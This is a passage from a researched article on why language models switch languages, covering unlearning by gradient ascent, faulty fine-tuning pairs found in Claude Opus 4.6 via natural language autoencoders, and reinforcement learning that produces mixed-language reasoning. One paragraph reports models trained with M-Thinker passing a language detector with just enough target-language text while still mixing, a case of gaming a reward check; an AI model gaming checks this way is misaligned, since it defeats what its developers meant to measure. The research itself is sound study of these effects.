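Low scores can hide other failures too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, used gradient ascent on Llama 3.2 1B and then asked about the jobs of an invented author's parents. The model kept repeating the word "always", which scored zero on every measure and so looked like perfect forgetting. A suppressed fact can also remain easy to recover. In an example from *ReLearn* (2025), a model that had unlearned an address repeated "at" 128 times when run in one 16-bit number format, but gave the street and the city when run in a slightly different one.

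### The escape-route hypothesis

Hwang and colleagues suggest that the model meets the objective by switching to tokens with the same meaning in another language. Gradient ascent makes the English answer less probable, but probabilities must add up to 100%, so something else has to become more probable. In a model with closely aligned languages, that can be a translation of the answer. A model without such close alignment, like Llama 2, has to move the probability to other English tokens.

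An invented example shows how this could work at the first token of an answer. Suppose that training lowers the score of "This" and leaves all the other scores alone. The other tokens then keep their proportions and share out whatever "This" loses. If its probability falls from $p$ to $p'$, any other token with probability $s$ rises to

$$s' = s\,\frac{1-p'}{1-p}$$

In the table, 这 is the first character of the Chinese answer, and training reduces "This" from 97% to 10%.

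| Token | Multilingual model, before | After | English-centred model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This" | 97% | 10% | 97% | 10% |
| 这 | 2% | 60% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| "The" | 0.6% | 18% | 2% | 60% |
| All others | 0.4% | 12% | 0.99% | 29.7% |

Both models have unlearned the same English answer, but only the multilingual one switches to Chinese. It switches early, with the Chinese character becoming the most likely choice as soon as the probability of "This" drops below 40%. Once the model has written that character, it easily continues with the rest of the memorised Chinese sentence, because the training never made that sentence less likely.

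The same thing happens within a single language. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, point out that the suppressed probability may move to a synonym. Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect. In their example, a model had memorised that an invented author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". After unlearning, the probability of that sentence was very low, but the model answered "She mainly writes in English." A Chinese answer to an English question may be an extreme paraphrase of the same kind.

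### What the controls show

Two controls in the study support the hypothesis. The table gives N-Mix scores for English questions.

| Model | Memorised in | Unlearned in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | Five languages | English | 100 |
| Qwen2 | Five languages | All five | 0.15 |
| Qwen2 | English | English | 0 to 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 | Five languages | English | 99.14 |
| Llama 3.1 | Five languages | All five | 0.85 |

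Unlearning in all five languages almost eliminated the switching, as expected if the model had been switching to languages in which it could still give the answers. But the result would also fit a simpler explanation, that English-only unlearning makes English less likely in general. This is plausible because Gurgurov and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B answer in Spanish or French just by switching off English neurons.

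In the other control, Qwen2 had memorised the profiles only in English, and it forgot many of the English answers without switching languages. Only 21% of the answers it had to forget still matched exactly. Qwen2 can write Chinese well, so a general loss of English should have produced some Chinese here too. To switch, the model also seems to need a memorised answer in the other language. The control isn't perfect, because training only on English answers also makes every English alternative more likely than a Chinese one.

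Llama 2 didn't switch languages, even though it had ready-made answers in all five. To explain this, Hwang and colleagues measured how similarly each model represents the same material in English and in other languages. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. It averaged 0.69 for Llama 2, 0.86 for Qwen2 and 0.88 for Llama 3.1. Qwen2 switched to Chinese and Llama 3.1 to Spanish, in each case the language with the model's highest score.

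This is weak support because the differences are small and the scores come from the first layer, where activations still depend heavily on the individual tokens. In Llama 3.1, Spanish scores 0.94 and German 0.93, yet the model tended to choose Spanish. Alignment could also make the model less likely to switch languages, since the more closely two languages share their representations, the more a push against an English answer should weaken its translation. This happened to some extent in Qwen2, which had memorised the Chinese answers almost perfectly. After English-only unlearning, it gave only 64% of those it was supposed to forget.

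Some of the answers that switched languages were also wrong. When asked in English what Susan Ashley does for a living, Llama 3.1 replied in Spanish that she is an accountant, but she is a pilot. If switching languages only avoided the English words and kept the fact, the Spanish answer should have been right.

The hardest results to explain are the German, Russian and Korean questions that Qwen2 answered in Chinese. Training never suppressed the German answers, so direct suppression can't explain why the model switched away from German. Perhaps training against English weakened a signal that several languages share, leaving Chinese as the strongest language. But Llama 3.1 rarely switched on German questions and never on Hindi or Thai ones, so any such side effect must depend on the model.

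It is easier to explain why the model switches languages on English questions about people it was supposed to remember. All seven English templates begin with "This person", so training the model against "This" in 14 answers would also make the word less likely in the other 266. If this is the reason, the model should switch less when the answers have more varied openings.

Gradient difference made the model switch languages about as often as gradient ascent did, even though it adds a term that rewards the English answers about everyone else, and a Chinese answer to those questions makes its loss much larger. The training may have been too short for this term to help. At the start, the model already gives the retained answers a probability close to 1, so the term has almost no effect until unlearning has made those answers less likely. The batch size was 28, so if an epoch is one pass through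 the 14 answers to forget, the four epochs of training were only about four weight updates.

Asking the unlearned models ordinary English questions, such as how to boil an egg, would help distinguish these explanations. Answers in Chinese or Spanish would mean that the training had suppressed English itself, while answers in English would mean that the effect was limited to the profiles or their templates.

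### Other ways of unlearning

Hwang and colleagues expected negative preference optimisation (NPO), a popular alternative to gradient ascent, to cause similar switching, but they didn't test it. Its loss, as Li and colleagues write it, is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p(a\mid q)}{p_0(a\mid q)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $p_0$ is the probability before unlearning and $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss changes. As the answer's probability approaches zero, so does the loss, and the push fades away instead of continuing for ever. That protects the rest of the model, but it probably wouldn't prevent a switch. In the example above, Chinese takes the lead while "This" still has a probability of 40%.

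In the closest later experiment, *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on facts about recent events in ten languages. They then made the model unlearn some of those facts in one language at a time, using six methods, including gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO. This is nearly the setting in which Hwang and colleagues found switching, but the main scores can't confirm that this model switched languages too. With NPO, the average ROUGE-L score for facts the model should keep was 0.74 in the language of unlearning and 0.39 in the other nine, compared with 0.76 before unlearning. Either lost knowledge or answers in the wrong language could cause that gap.

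In a more direct test of the escape route, they asked questions in the language used for unlearning and told the model to answer in a different one. If the facts had survived in other languages, this should have raised the average score for the facts to forget. Instead, the score fell from 0.066 to 0.024. Scores for the facts to keep also fell, so the model may just have been worse at answering in another language. The result is still some evidence that the escape route is not always open.

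Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, 2026) scored answers by meaning, so a correct answer in the wrong language would still count as remembered. Their main method trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know" to the memorised answer, so the probability lost by that answer can move to the reply. In Qwen 2.5 7B, English unlearning reduced the score on English questions from 93 to about 3. However, the model had memorised these facts only in English, and Hwang and colleagues found no switching for facts memorised only in English, even with gradient ascent.

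Xiang and colleagues also compared activations before and after unlearning. In the early and middle layers, a question and its translation stayed about as similar to each other as before. Most of the change came in the later layers, which turn a meaning into words of a particular language, so it could plausibly alter the language and leave the fact intact. The researchers used other invented authors to compute the average shift that unlearning causes. Subtracting this shift from the activations recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma 2 9B, so the facts had partly survived.

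Lu and Koehn (2024), in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety*, describe unlearning as pushing information across languages. They taught Llama 3 8B false news stories in one language, then used gradient difference to unlearn them in 20 others. Afterwards, the model repeated the false stories 30% more often when asked in English, and 117% more often when asked in languages with little training data. These figures don't measure which language the model answers in. Even before unlearning, 89% of its answers to questions about real news in German, French, Chinese or Russian contained English, so English answers afterwards wouldn't by themselves show that unlearning made it switch languages.

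Unlearning in every language prevents the switch but may leave some of the facts in place. In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, a follow-up from the group that discovered the effect, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on profiles in eight languages, then unlearned some of them in all eight. They took the facts that the model no longer gave in one language and counted how many it still gave in another. With NPO, the average share was 15% when they unlearned 1% of the profiles and 37% when they unlearned 3%. The judge saw every answer in English translation, so we can't tell from these figures whether any answers were in the wrong language.

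Developers may not know which languages a model has memorised a fact in. A method from Li and colleagues might avoid this problem by sampling the model's most confident answers during unlearning and suppressing those too. If the model began to answer in Chinese, the method would then suppress the Chinese answer. They designed it to catch English paraphrases, so its effect on language switching is not yet known.

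Another approach could make switching worse. Zhai and colleagues even out the scores of the most probable tokens at the start of a sensitive phrase, rather than pushing down a single token, so that no token is clearly the most likely. If the model had memorised the phrase in several languages, those tokens might include its translations. Marchisio and colleagues found that switches tend to happen when the distribution is flat.

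### Editing single facts

Editing replaces one fact with another, for example by making a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A well-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes a single weight matrix $W$ in a feed-forward layer:

$$W' = W + uv^{\top}$$

The vector $v$ responds to the subject, here the Eiffel Tower, and $u$ encodes the new fact. Text about other subjects should hardly activate $v$, so the edit should not affect the model's output on that text.

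The evidence on how such edits affect the output language is indirect. Xiang and colleagues cite a later version of Lu and Koehn's study as showing that ROME and gradient difference have similar effects across languages. That finding is about whether a change made in one language carries over to questions in another, so we can infer little from it about which language the model answers in.

If the escape-route hypothesis is right, editing should cause less language switching than gradient ascent, because an edit shifts probability from the old answer to a specific new one. Switching would be more likely after an edit that only partly works. If the edit doesn't make "Rome" likely enough, the model could still give the old answer in another language, and a test that searches the output for the English word "Paris" would miss 巴黎.

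## How fine-tuning data can teach a model to switch

Hwang and colleagues found that unlearning can make a model switch languages by lowering the probability of its English answers. Fine-tuning can have the same effect by raising the probability of answers in another language. This seems to have happened during the training of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) sometimes responded in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish to prompts written entirely in English.

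In February 2026, Anthropic gave an example in the model's system card, a report on its tests before release. A user wrote at 3 AM that they were drinking vodka and felt like dying, but worried about who would take care of their mother, who was asleep in the next room. The model answered in Russian, although the message mentioned neither Russia nor the user's nationality. The model's activations suggested that the cause was something other than the word "vodka", the most obvious candidate.

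### Describing activations in words

The researchers read these activations with a natural language autoencoder, which the system card calls an activation oracle. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

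If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ the description and $\hat{h}(z)$ the rebuilt activation, training minimises the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. Nobody knows what an activation means, so it helps that this training doesn't require labels for it.

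Nothing in this objective requires the description to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written of short pieces of text. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

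Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

For an unexplained language switch, this method has an advantage over asking a direct question about the activation, because the verbalizer isn't given a hint about the answer. A tool asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" might answer yes because the question suggests it.

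### What the descriptions contained

In the vodka message, the first sign of Russian came at the sixth word, "next", where the description of the activation included the phrase "the text opens with Russian". A sparse-autoencoder feature that makes words such as "Russia" and "Moscow" more likely also became active there. Four words later, at "sitting", the description called the message "broken English, likely translated from Russian". A language model's activation at one word can't depend on later words, so "vodka", which comes three words after "sitting", can't have affected these activations.

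Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The model still answered in Russian.

They also examined five transcripts, one for each language, by searching the descriptions for language names. In each transcript, the name of the language the model eventually used appeared persistently, well before the model wrote anything in it. The names of other foreign languages hardly appeared.

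The model seemed fixated on the user's "real" language, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue to it. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts of some foreign-language conversations in the fine-tuning data into English but left the responses as they were. When they searched the data, they found such examples.

### The rule that such examples teach

When an English prompt in the fine-tuning data comes with a Russian response, the model can predict that response better if it can tell that the prompt was originally Russian. Translated prompts still contain clues, such as slightly unnatural phrasing or details of daily life that are more common in one country than another. None of them needs to be strong, because their effects multiply:

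$$\frac{p(\text{Russian}\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)}{p(\text{English}\mid c_1,\dots,c_n)} = \frac{p(\text{Russian})}{p(\text{English})}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(c_i\mid \text{Russian})}{p(c_i\mid \text{English})}$$

"Russian" and "English" refer to the language of the response, and each $c_i$ is a clue in the prompt. The formula assumes the clues are independent once the language of the response is known.

Suppose that 1% of the English prompts in the training data have Russian responses and the rest have English ones. Suppose also that each clue is ten times as common in the prompts with Russian responses. A model that learned these proportions exactly would give the following probabilities, ignoring any clues that are absent:

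| Clues in the prompt | Probability of a Russian response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 3 | 91.0% |
| 4 | 99.0% |

Most English prompts would get English answers, so ordinary tests could easily miss the fault. But a prompt with several clues would usually get a Russian answer, and removing one clue might not change that. If "vodka" were the fourth clue, replacing it with "champagne" would lower the probability of a Russian answer only from 99% to 91%.

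The faulty examples reward a model for inferring which language a prompt was translated from. This differs slightly from inferring the user's native language, but the two are hard to separate in practice because people writing in a second language often carry over phrasing from their first. These users would therefore be the most likely to get an answer in the wrong language, even if they had chosen to write in English.

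The models may already have been able to guess a writer's native language. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3-8B English essays by native speakers of nine languages and asked it to identify each writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question they tried, the model did better when it was given descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it was given the essay itself. Its activations therefore seem to contain more information about the writer's native language than it can report when asked.

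Bazzani and Mossing chose native language as the attribute because guessing it could help a model predict the next word. For example, Korean and Spanish speakers tend to make different mistakes in English, so guessing a writer's native language helps to predict the next mistake. If Opus 4.6 had already learned to make such guesses from ordinary text, it only had to learn from the faulty examples to connect the guess to the language of its answer.

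This kind of switch can happen while the model processes the prompt normally. The model could infer the user's likely language and apply the rule that its training had rewarded. Strong steering can instead cause a switch by doing general damage to the activations.

### How far the evidence goes

The faulty examples are a convincing explanation, mainly because the researchers predicted them before finding them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that this training data caused the switches. The paper itself says, more cautiously, that the data corroborates the hypothesis. Neither reports retraining the model without the faulty examples, which would be the most direct test. Neither gives the number of faulty examples or how often the early checkpoints switched languages, so the evidence is a set of cases and doesn't measure language drift.

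Five transcripts are also a small sample, and all five ended in a switch. It would be useful to compare them with English prompts that contain similar clues but that the model answered in English. If the descriptions of those prompts named foreign languages just as often, representing the user's language would not be enough to cause a switch.

Searching for language names is also a crude measure, because a description that included "not a Russian speaker" or referred to Russian food would count as a mention of Russian.

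Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the descriptions' claims against the original text, and a substantial share were false. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. The user's language is a general theme that recurred throughout each transcript, so claims about it are of the more reliable kind. But the claim that the model *believes* the user is Russian can't be checked in the same way, because these checks cover only claims about the text.

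*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that invented claims in the descriptions became more common as reconstruction improved. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a problem with the training objective itself. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

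For example, the verbalizer and the reconstructor might both learn to use "Russian speaker" to label any clumsy English. The reconstruction would succeed even if the model did not represent where the user came from. This error can't explain all the evidence, because the descriptions named a different language in each of the five transcripts, and the model then used that language each time.

It is harder to rule out that the verbalizer made the guess itself. An activation might represent only the odd phrasing, from which the verbalizer could infer that the writer was Russian. The verbalizer might also have learned the same habit from the same faulty examples, since Anthropic built it from an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6. The sparse-autoencoder feature helps here because it comes from a much simpler calculation, which leaves less room for inference, but Anthropic reports that check only for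 the Russian case.

Editing a description would test whether the represented language causes the switch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a rhyme. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and made matching changes to related words. They rebuilt one activation from the original description and one from the edited description, and used the difference between them as a steering vector:

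$$h' = h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\hat{h}(z_{\text{edited}})-\hat{h}(z)}{\lVert \hat{h}(z_{\text{edited}})-\hat{h}(z)\rVert}$$

About half the time, the steering made the model end the couplet with "mouse" or a rhyme for it. An equivalent test for the vodka message would change "Russian" to "English" in the descriptions and check whether the model answered in English. No such test was reported for the language switches.

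### Other evidence that training pairs set the language

Studies of other models also suggest that fine-tuning pairs can teach a rule about which language to use. *CC-Tuning* (2025) compared several ways of fine-tuning multilingual models. One of them, SDRRL, is meant to transfer knowledge from languages with a lot of training data to languages with little, and its examples often pair an input in one language with an output in another. Models trained with SDRRL frequently switched away from the prompt's language, while those trained with the other methods did so far less often. The methods differ in more than their data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the mismatched pairs.

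Fine-tuning on consistent pairs can instead reduce switching. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) studied models that call external software on a user's behalf and sometimes fill in the request in a language other than the user's. Fine-tuning on examples in the right language corrected a large share of these errors. The paper attributes this to the models already understanding the task and only having to imitate a regular pattern.

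Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, changed the training pairs and observed which rule the model followed. They began with Alibaba's Qwen3.6, which never reasoned in Greek on 1,000 Greek questions. After they fine-tuned it to reason in Greek, it did so on 98.7% of Greek questions, but it stopped obeying instructions about the language of its reasoning. It never reasoned in English when told to do so on 1,000 Greek questions, whereas the original model always had.

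The model could still reason in English, and did so on 99.3% of English questions. It had apparently learned to reason in the language of the question, even when told to use another. Kirouane and Petrocheilos then trained another version on both languages, pairing each Greek question and its Greek reasoning with the English original and its English reasoning. This version followed the instruction to reason in English on 44.8% of the Greek questions.

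The effect of the pairs also depended on the model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS still followed the instruction 95% of the time after the same Greek-only training that had made Qwen ignore it. Two Nvidia models never followed it, even after training on pairs in both languages. The same examples can teach different models different rules, and nobody has yet explained why. So another company's model might have reacted differently to the faulty examples in Opus 4.6's training data.

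### Drift toward the language of the training data

Fine-tuning can also make a model more likely to answer in whichever language dominates the training examples, even if every training response is in the same language as its prompt. Marchisio and colleagues tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning the base version of Command R on two sets of instructions. When all the examples were in English, 77.8% of the model's responses to prompts in various languages passed the line-level test. When 10% of the examples were in other languages, 98.3% passed.

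English-only examples leave the rule ambiguous. A model could learn to answer in the language of the prompt or to answer in English whatever the prompt, and both rules fit the data perfectly. Suppose that a model follows one of these rules with 99% confidence and gives the remaining 1% to the correct language whenever the rule is wrong. On English-only data, the average loss from choosing the language is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01, under either rule. If 10% of the examples are in other languages, the loss from always answering in English becomes

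$$0.9\,(-\ln 0.99)+0.1\,(-\ln 0.01) \approx 0.47$$

while the loss from following the prompt stays at 0.01. Even a small share of other languages therefore makes training strongly favour answering in the language of the prompt.

The extra examples did not help when the prompt was in English and asked for an answer in another language. The pass rate was 78.3% after English-only training and 78.2% after multilingual training. Matching the language of the prompt does not help in that case because the user has asked for a different one.

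This kind of drift should cause switches from languages that are rare in the training data to its main language. The switches in Opus 4.6 went the other way, from English into five other languages. The mismatched examples can explain these switches, but a general pull toward English can't.

Fine-tuning a model in one language doesn't always make it use that language when prompted in another. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's first fine-tuned version of Qwen learned to reason in Greek, but it did not start reasoning in Greek about English questions. It had probably been trained on so much English already that the new examples didn't weaken its tendency to answer English questions in English.

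A study of Bangladeshi law shows most clearly how much switching fine-tuning can remove. Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 2,165 legal questions and answers, 1,211 in Bangla and 954 in English. They tested the models on the country's bar exams from 2022 and 2023. The table shows the share of answers to Bangla questions that were mostly in English.

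| Model size (parameters) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 53.2% | 0.7% |
| 2 billion | 44.0% | 0.2% |
| 4 billion | 44.7% | 0.7% |

Mahadi and colleagues call these English answers language drift, but the models gave them before the fine-tuning, which almost eliminated them. The models may have shifted toward Bangla because it made up more than half of the training data, or they may have learned from the pairs in both languages to match the language of the question. Training a version only on the English examples would help separate these explanations.

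Some of the improvement may come from the different prompts. The fine-tuned models got the short template used in training. The original models did not follow its answer format in early trials, so the researchers gave them a prompt that spelled out the format, including a last line beginning with the English word "Answer". This may have made English answers more likely. The 0.7% figure for the largest fine-tuned model covers only 1,204 of the 1,800 outputs, because the others contained no visible text outside a block reserved for reasoning.

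Models sometimes answered in the right language but got the answer wrong. The researchers gave credit for a question only if the model answered it correctly in all three runs. By this measure, the largest model's average score on the Bangla exams rose from 15.7 to 17.3 out of 100 after fine-tuning, but its score on the English versions fell from 38.2 to 32.3.

In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in longer reasoning. They gave Qwen3-4B competition mathematics problems in Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian, and asked it to reason in the language of the problem. It did so 39.8% of the time, almost entirely on the Chinese and Russian problems, and nearly always reasoned in English on the others. After fine-tuning on about 43,000 examples split evenly among those five languages and English, it used the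 requested language 99.4% of the time.

The share of responses in these five languages that never ended rose from 4.7% to 21.1%, mostly because the model got stuck repeating itself. Its accuracy also fell, including from 86.2% to 74.1% on the English problems. Li and colleagues also trained one version on English examples alone and five others on one language each, and the accuracy of all six on English problems fell to between 73.7% and 76.2%. The loss therefore seems to come from the additional fine-tuning itself and not from teaching the model to reason in several languages.

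## Why reinforcement learning produces reasoning in mixed languages

In fine-tuning, a model learns from examples which language to use. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) provides no such examples and rewards only the final answer. Several models trained this way have mixed languages in their reasoning. The best known is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025.

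### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on human-written answers because they suspected it would keep the model from finding better ways to reason. They used a short template to instruct the model to reason first and then answer. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt received one reward if its final answer was right and another if its reasoning was placed between the required markers. Neither reward depended on the content or language of the reasoning.

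Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and occasionally mixed English and Chinese in one trace. Guo and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They suspect the cause is the pretraining data, which was mostly in those two languages.

To make R1, a more readable successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the same base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, followed by more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning. The model still often mixed languages during the second round, particularly when the prompts were in several languages.

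### Why a right answer reinforces the language of its reasoning

DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the attempts at one question with each other. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ out of $G$, the advantage of that attempt is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

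Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question in Chinese. It reasons in Chinese in attempts A and D, in Chinese with some English in B, and entirely in English in C. A, B and C reach the right answer and get a reward of 1, while D gets it wrong and receives 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A, B and C each have an advantage of 0.58 and D has one of −1.73. If all four also receive the reward for correct formatting, the advantages stay the same because every score rises by the same amount.

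Leaving aside a limit on the size of each update, training changes the log-probability of an attempt in proportion to its advantage. That log-probability is a sum over the attempt's tokens:

$$A_i\log p(o_i\mid q)=\sum_t A_i\log p(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_i$ is the attempt, and $o_{i,t}$ is its token at position $t$. Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, so the English words in B become more likely in that context even if they contributed nothing to the answer.

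DeepSeek's version of GRPO also penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, which could in principle preserve its language habits. But the penalty's weight was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

If mixed and single-language attempts are right equally often, the reward doesn't consistently push the model toward either. But even a small difference in accuracy can compound over many updates. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of a mixed attempt by 1.05. A model that mixes languages in 2% of its attempts would then do so in 73% of them after 100 updates.

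Researchers disagree about whether mixed-language attempts succeed more often, and why they would. Combining two languages might help a model reason. Mixed attempts might instead succeed more often only because they contain more of the model's strongest language, in which case a trace entirely in that language should do at least as well. Or mixing might have no benefit and be a by-product that training doesn't penalise. Fine-tuning usually teaches a model to keep to one language, and once training stops rewarding this, unrelated changes to the weights may gradually undo it.

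### Rewarding a single language

R1's language consistency reward is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language:

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words}}$$

Guo and colleagues added this directly to the other rewards. If a right answer earns 1, the four attempts now compare as follows:

| Attempt | Answer | Words in Chinese | Advantage without language reward | Total reward with it | Advantage with it |
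|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Chinese | Right | 100% | 0.58 | 2.0 | 1.41 |
| B: Chinese and English | Right | 60% | 0.58 | 1.6 | 0.47 |
| C: English | Right | 0% | 0.58 | 1.0 | −0.94 |
| D: Chinese | Wrong | 100% | −1.73 | 1.0 | −0.94 |

The new reward puts A ahead of B, as intended, but it also scores C, which has the right answer, no higher than D, which has the wrong one. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the language reward only to right answers, at half the weight of the correctness reward. Under this rule, C would earn 1 and D would earn nothing.

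To test whether R1's language-consistency reward reduces performance, Guo and colleagues trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model's language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward but remained stable with it. The reward left the model's score on a mathematics benchmark about the same and slightly lowered its score on a coding benchmark.

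Later papers often cite this loss as a sign that mixing languages helps models reason. The loss is weak evidence for that, because adding any second reward can make training less effective at improving the first. The finished R1, which was trained with the language reward, scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME (79.8% versus 77.9%), although its training differed in many other ways.

A model can easily satisfy a cruder language reward while still mixing languages. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, which uses a detector to give each response a single language label and a stronger model to judge the reasoning. The resulting traces often contained many Chinese and English words, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. R1's reward would have penalised those words because it counts each one.

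### Which reasoning models mix languages

In January 2025, users noticed similar switches in OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which sometimes appeared to reason about English questions in Chinese or another language. OpenAI gave no explanation at the time. Some observers guessed that Chinese contractors had labelled some of the training data, and others that the model used whichever language suited each step. Nobody outside the company could test these guesses, and users saw only summaries of the reasoning.

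Models with public weights allow a closer look. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave ten models from Alibaba and DeepSeek the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in both Chinese and English. They removed formulas and common mathematical names before counting switches, so that "sin" in a Chinese sentence wouldn't count. These are some of the results for the Chinese versions:

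| Model | Training after pretraining | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | Includes RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR only | 10.9% | 0.21 |
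| DeepSeek-R1 | Includes RLVR | 27.1% | 4.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Fine-tuning on R1's outputs | 23.6% | 2.46 |

On the English versions, none of these models switched on more than 0.6% of the problems.

Li and colleagues conclude that language mixing begins during RLVR, but they call this preliminary because most of the models also had other kinds of training. R1-Zero should be the clearest test, since it had no other training after pretraining, but it switched languages on only 10.9% of the problems. Its base model switched on 32.2%, though Li and colleagues disregard that figure because the base model often produced irrelevant text.

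Oddly, R1 switched more often than R1-Zero, even though DeepSeek had trained R1 not to. Li and colleagues suspect that R1-Zero mixed less in their test because they always took the model's most probable token. Although R1 made many more switches, only 0.38% of its tokens were in the other language, compared with 0.82% for R1-Zero. If 0.38% of its words were also in the other language, R1 would lose only about 0.004 of its language reward. A difference that small hardly matters in a group with both right and wrong answers, but it matters more when the answers are all right or all wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards then magnifies it.

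Models can also learn to mix languages without reinforcement learning. The distilled Llama model in the table was trained on R1's outputs by ordinary fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues compared distilled models with the models they came from, using logic puzzles in six languages. After distillation, the average entropy of the languages in the reasoning rose from 0.07 to 0.23 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.17 to 0.26 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

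Li and colleagues found more direct evidence about reinforcement learning in checkpoints saved while a 1.5-billion-parameter model, already distilled from R1, was trained further with GRPO. On English problems, the share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25% at the start to 66% at step 400, 86% at step 1,200 and 100% at step 1,800.

Mixed responses also scored higher at the first four checkpoints. At step 800, for example, they averaged 0.68, compared with 0.44 for single-language ones. This difference would make GRPO reinforce mixing. At step 1,200, however, single-language responses did slightly better. All the shares are multiples of 1/64, so each checkpoint may have had only 64 responses, which would mean only nine were in a single language at step 1,200. Li and colleagues also appear to compare both groups with the average over all problems. If the model mixed languages more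 on easier problems, mixed responses would have scored higher even if mixing didn't help.

### Collapse into the dominant language

Training can also replace the user's language altogether. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) calls this cross-lingual collapse. The researchers translated GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, into five languages and trained three small models with GRPO on one language at a time. The table shows some of the results on GSM8K in the training language.

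| Model | Language | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words in that language before | Words in that language after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Korean | 6.6% | 46.5% | 93.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ukrainian | 53.8% | 70.9% | 82.9% | 0.3% |
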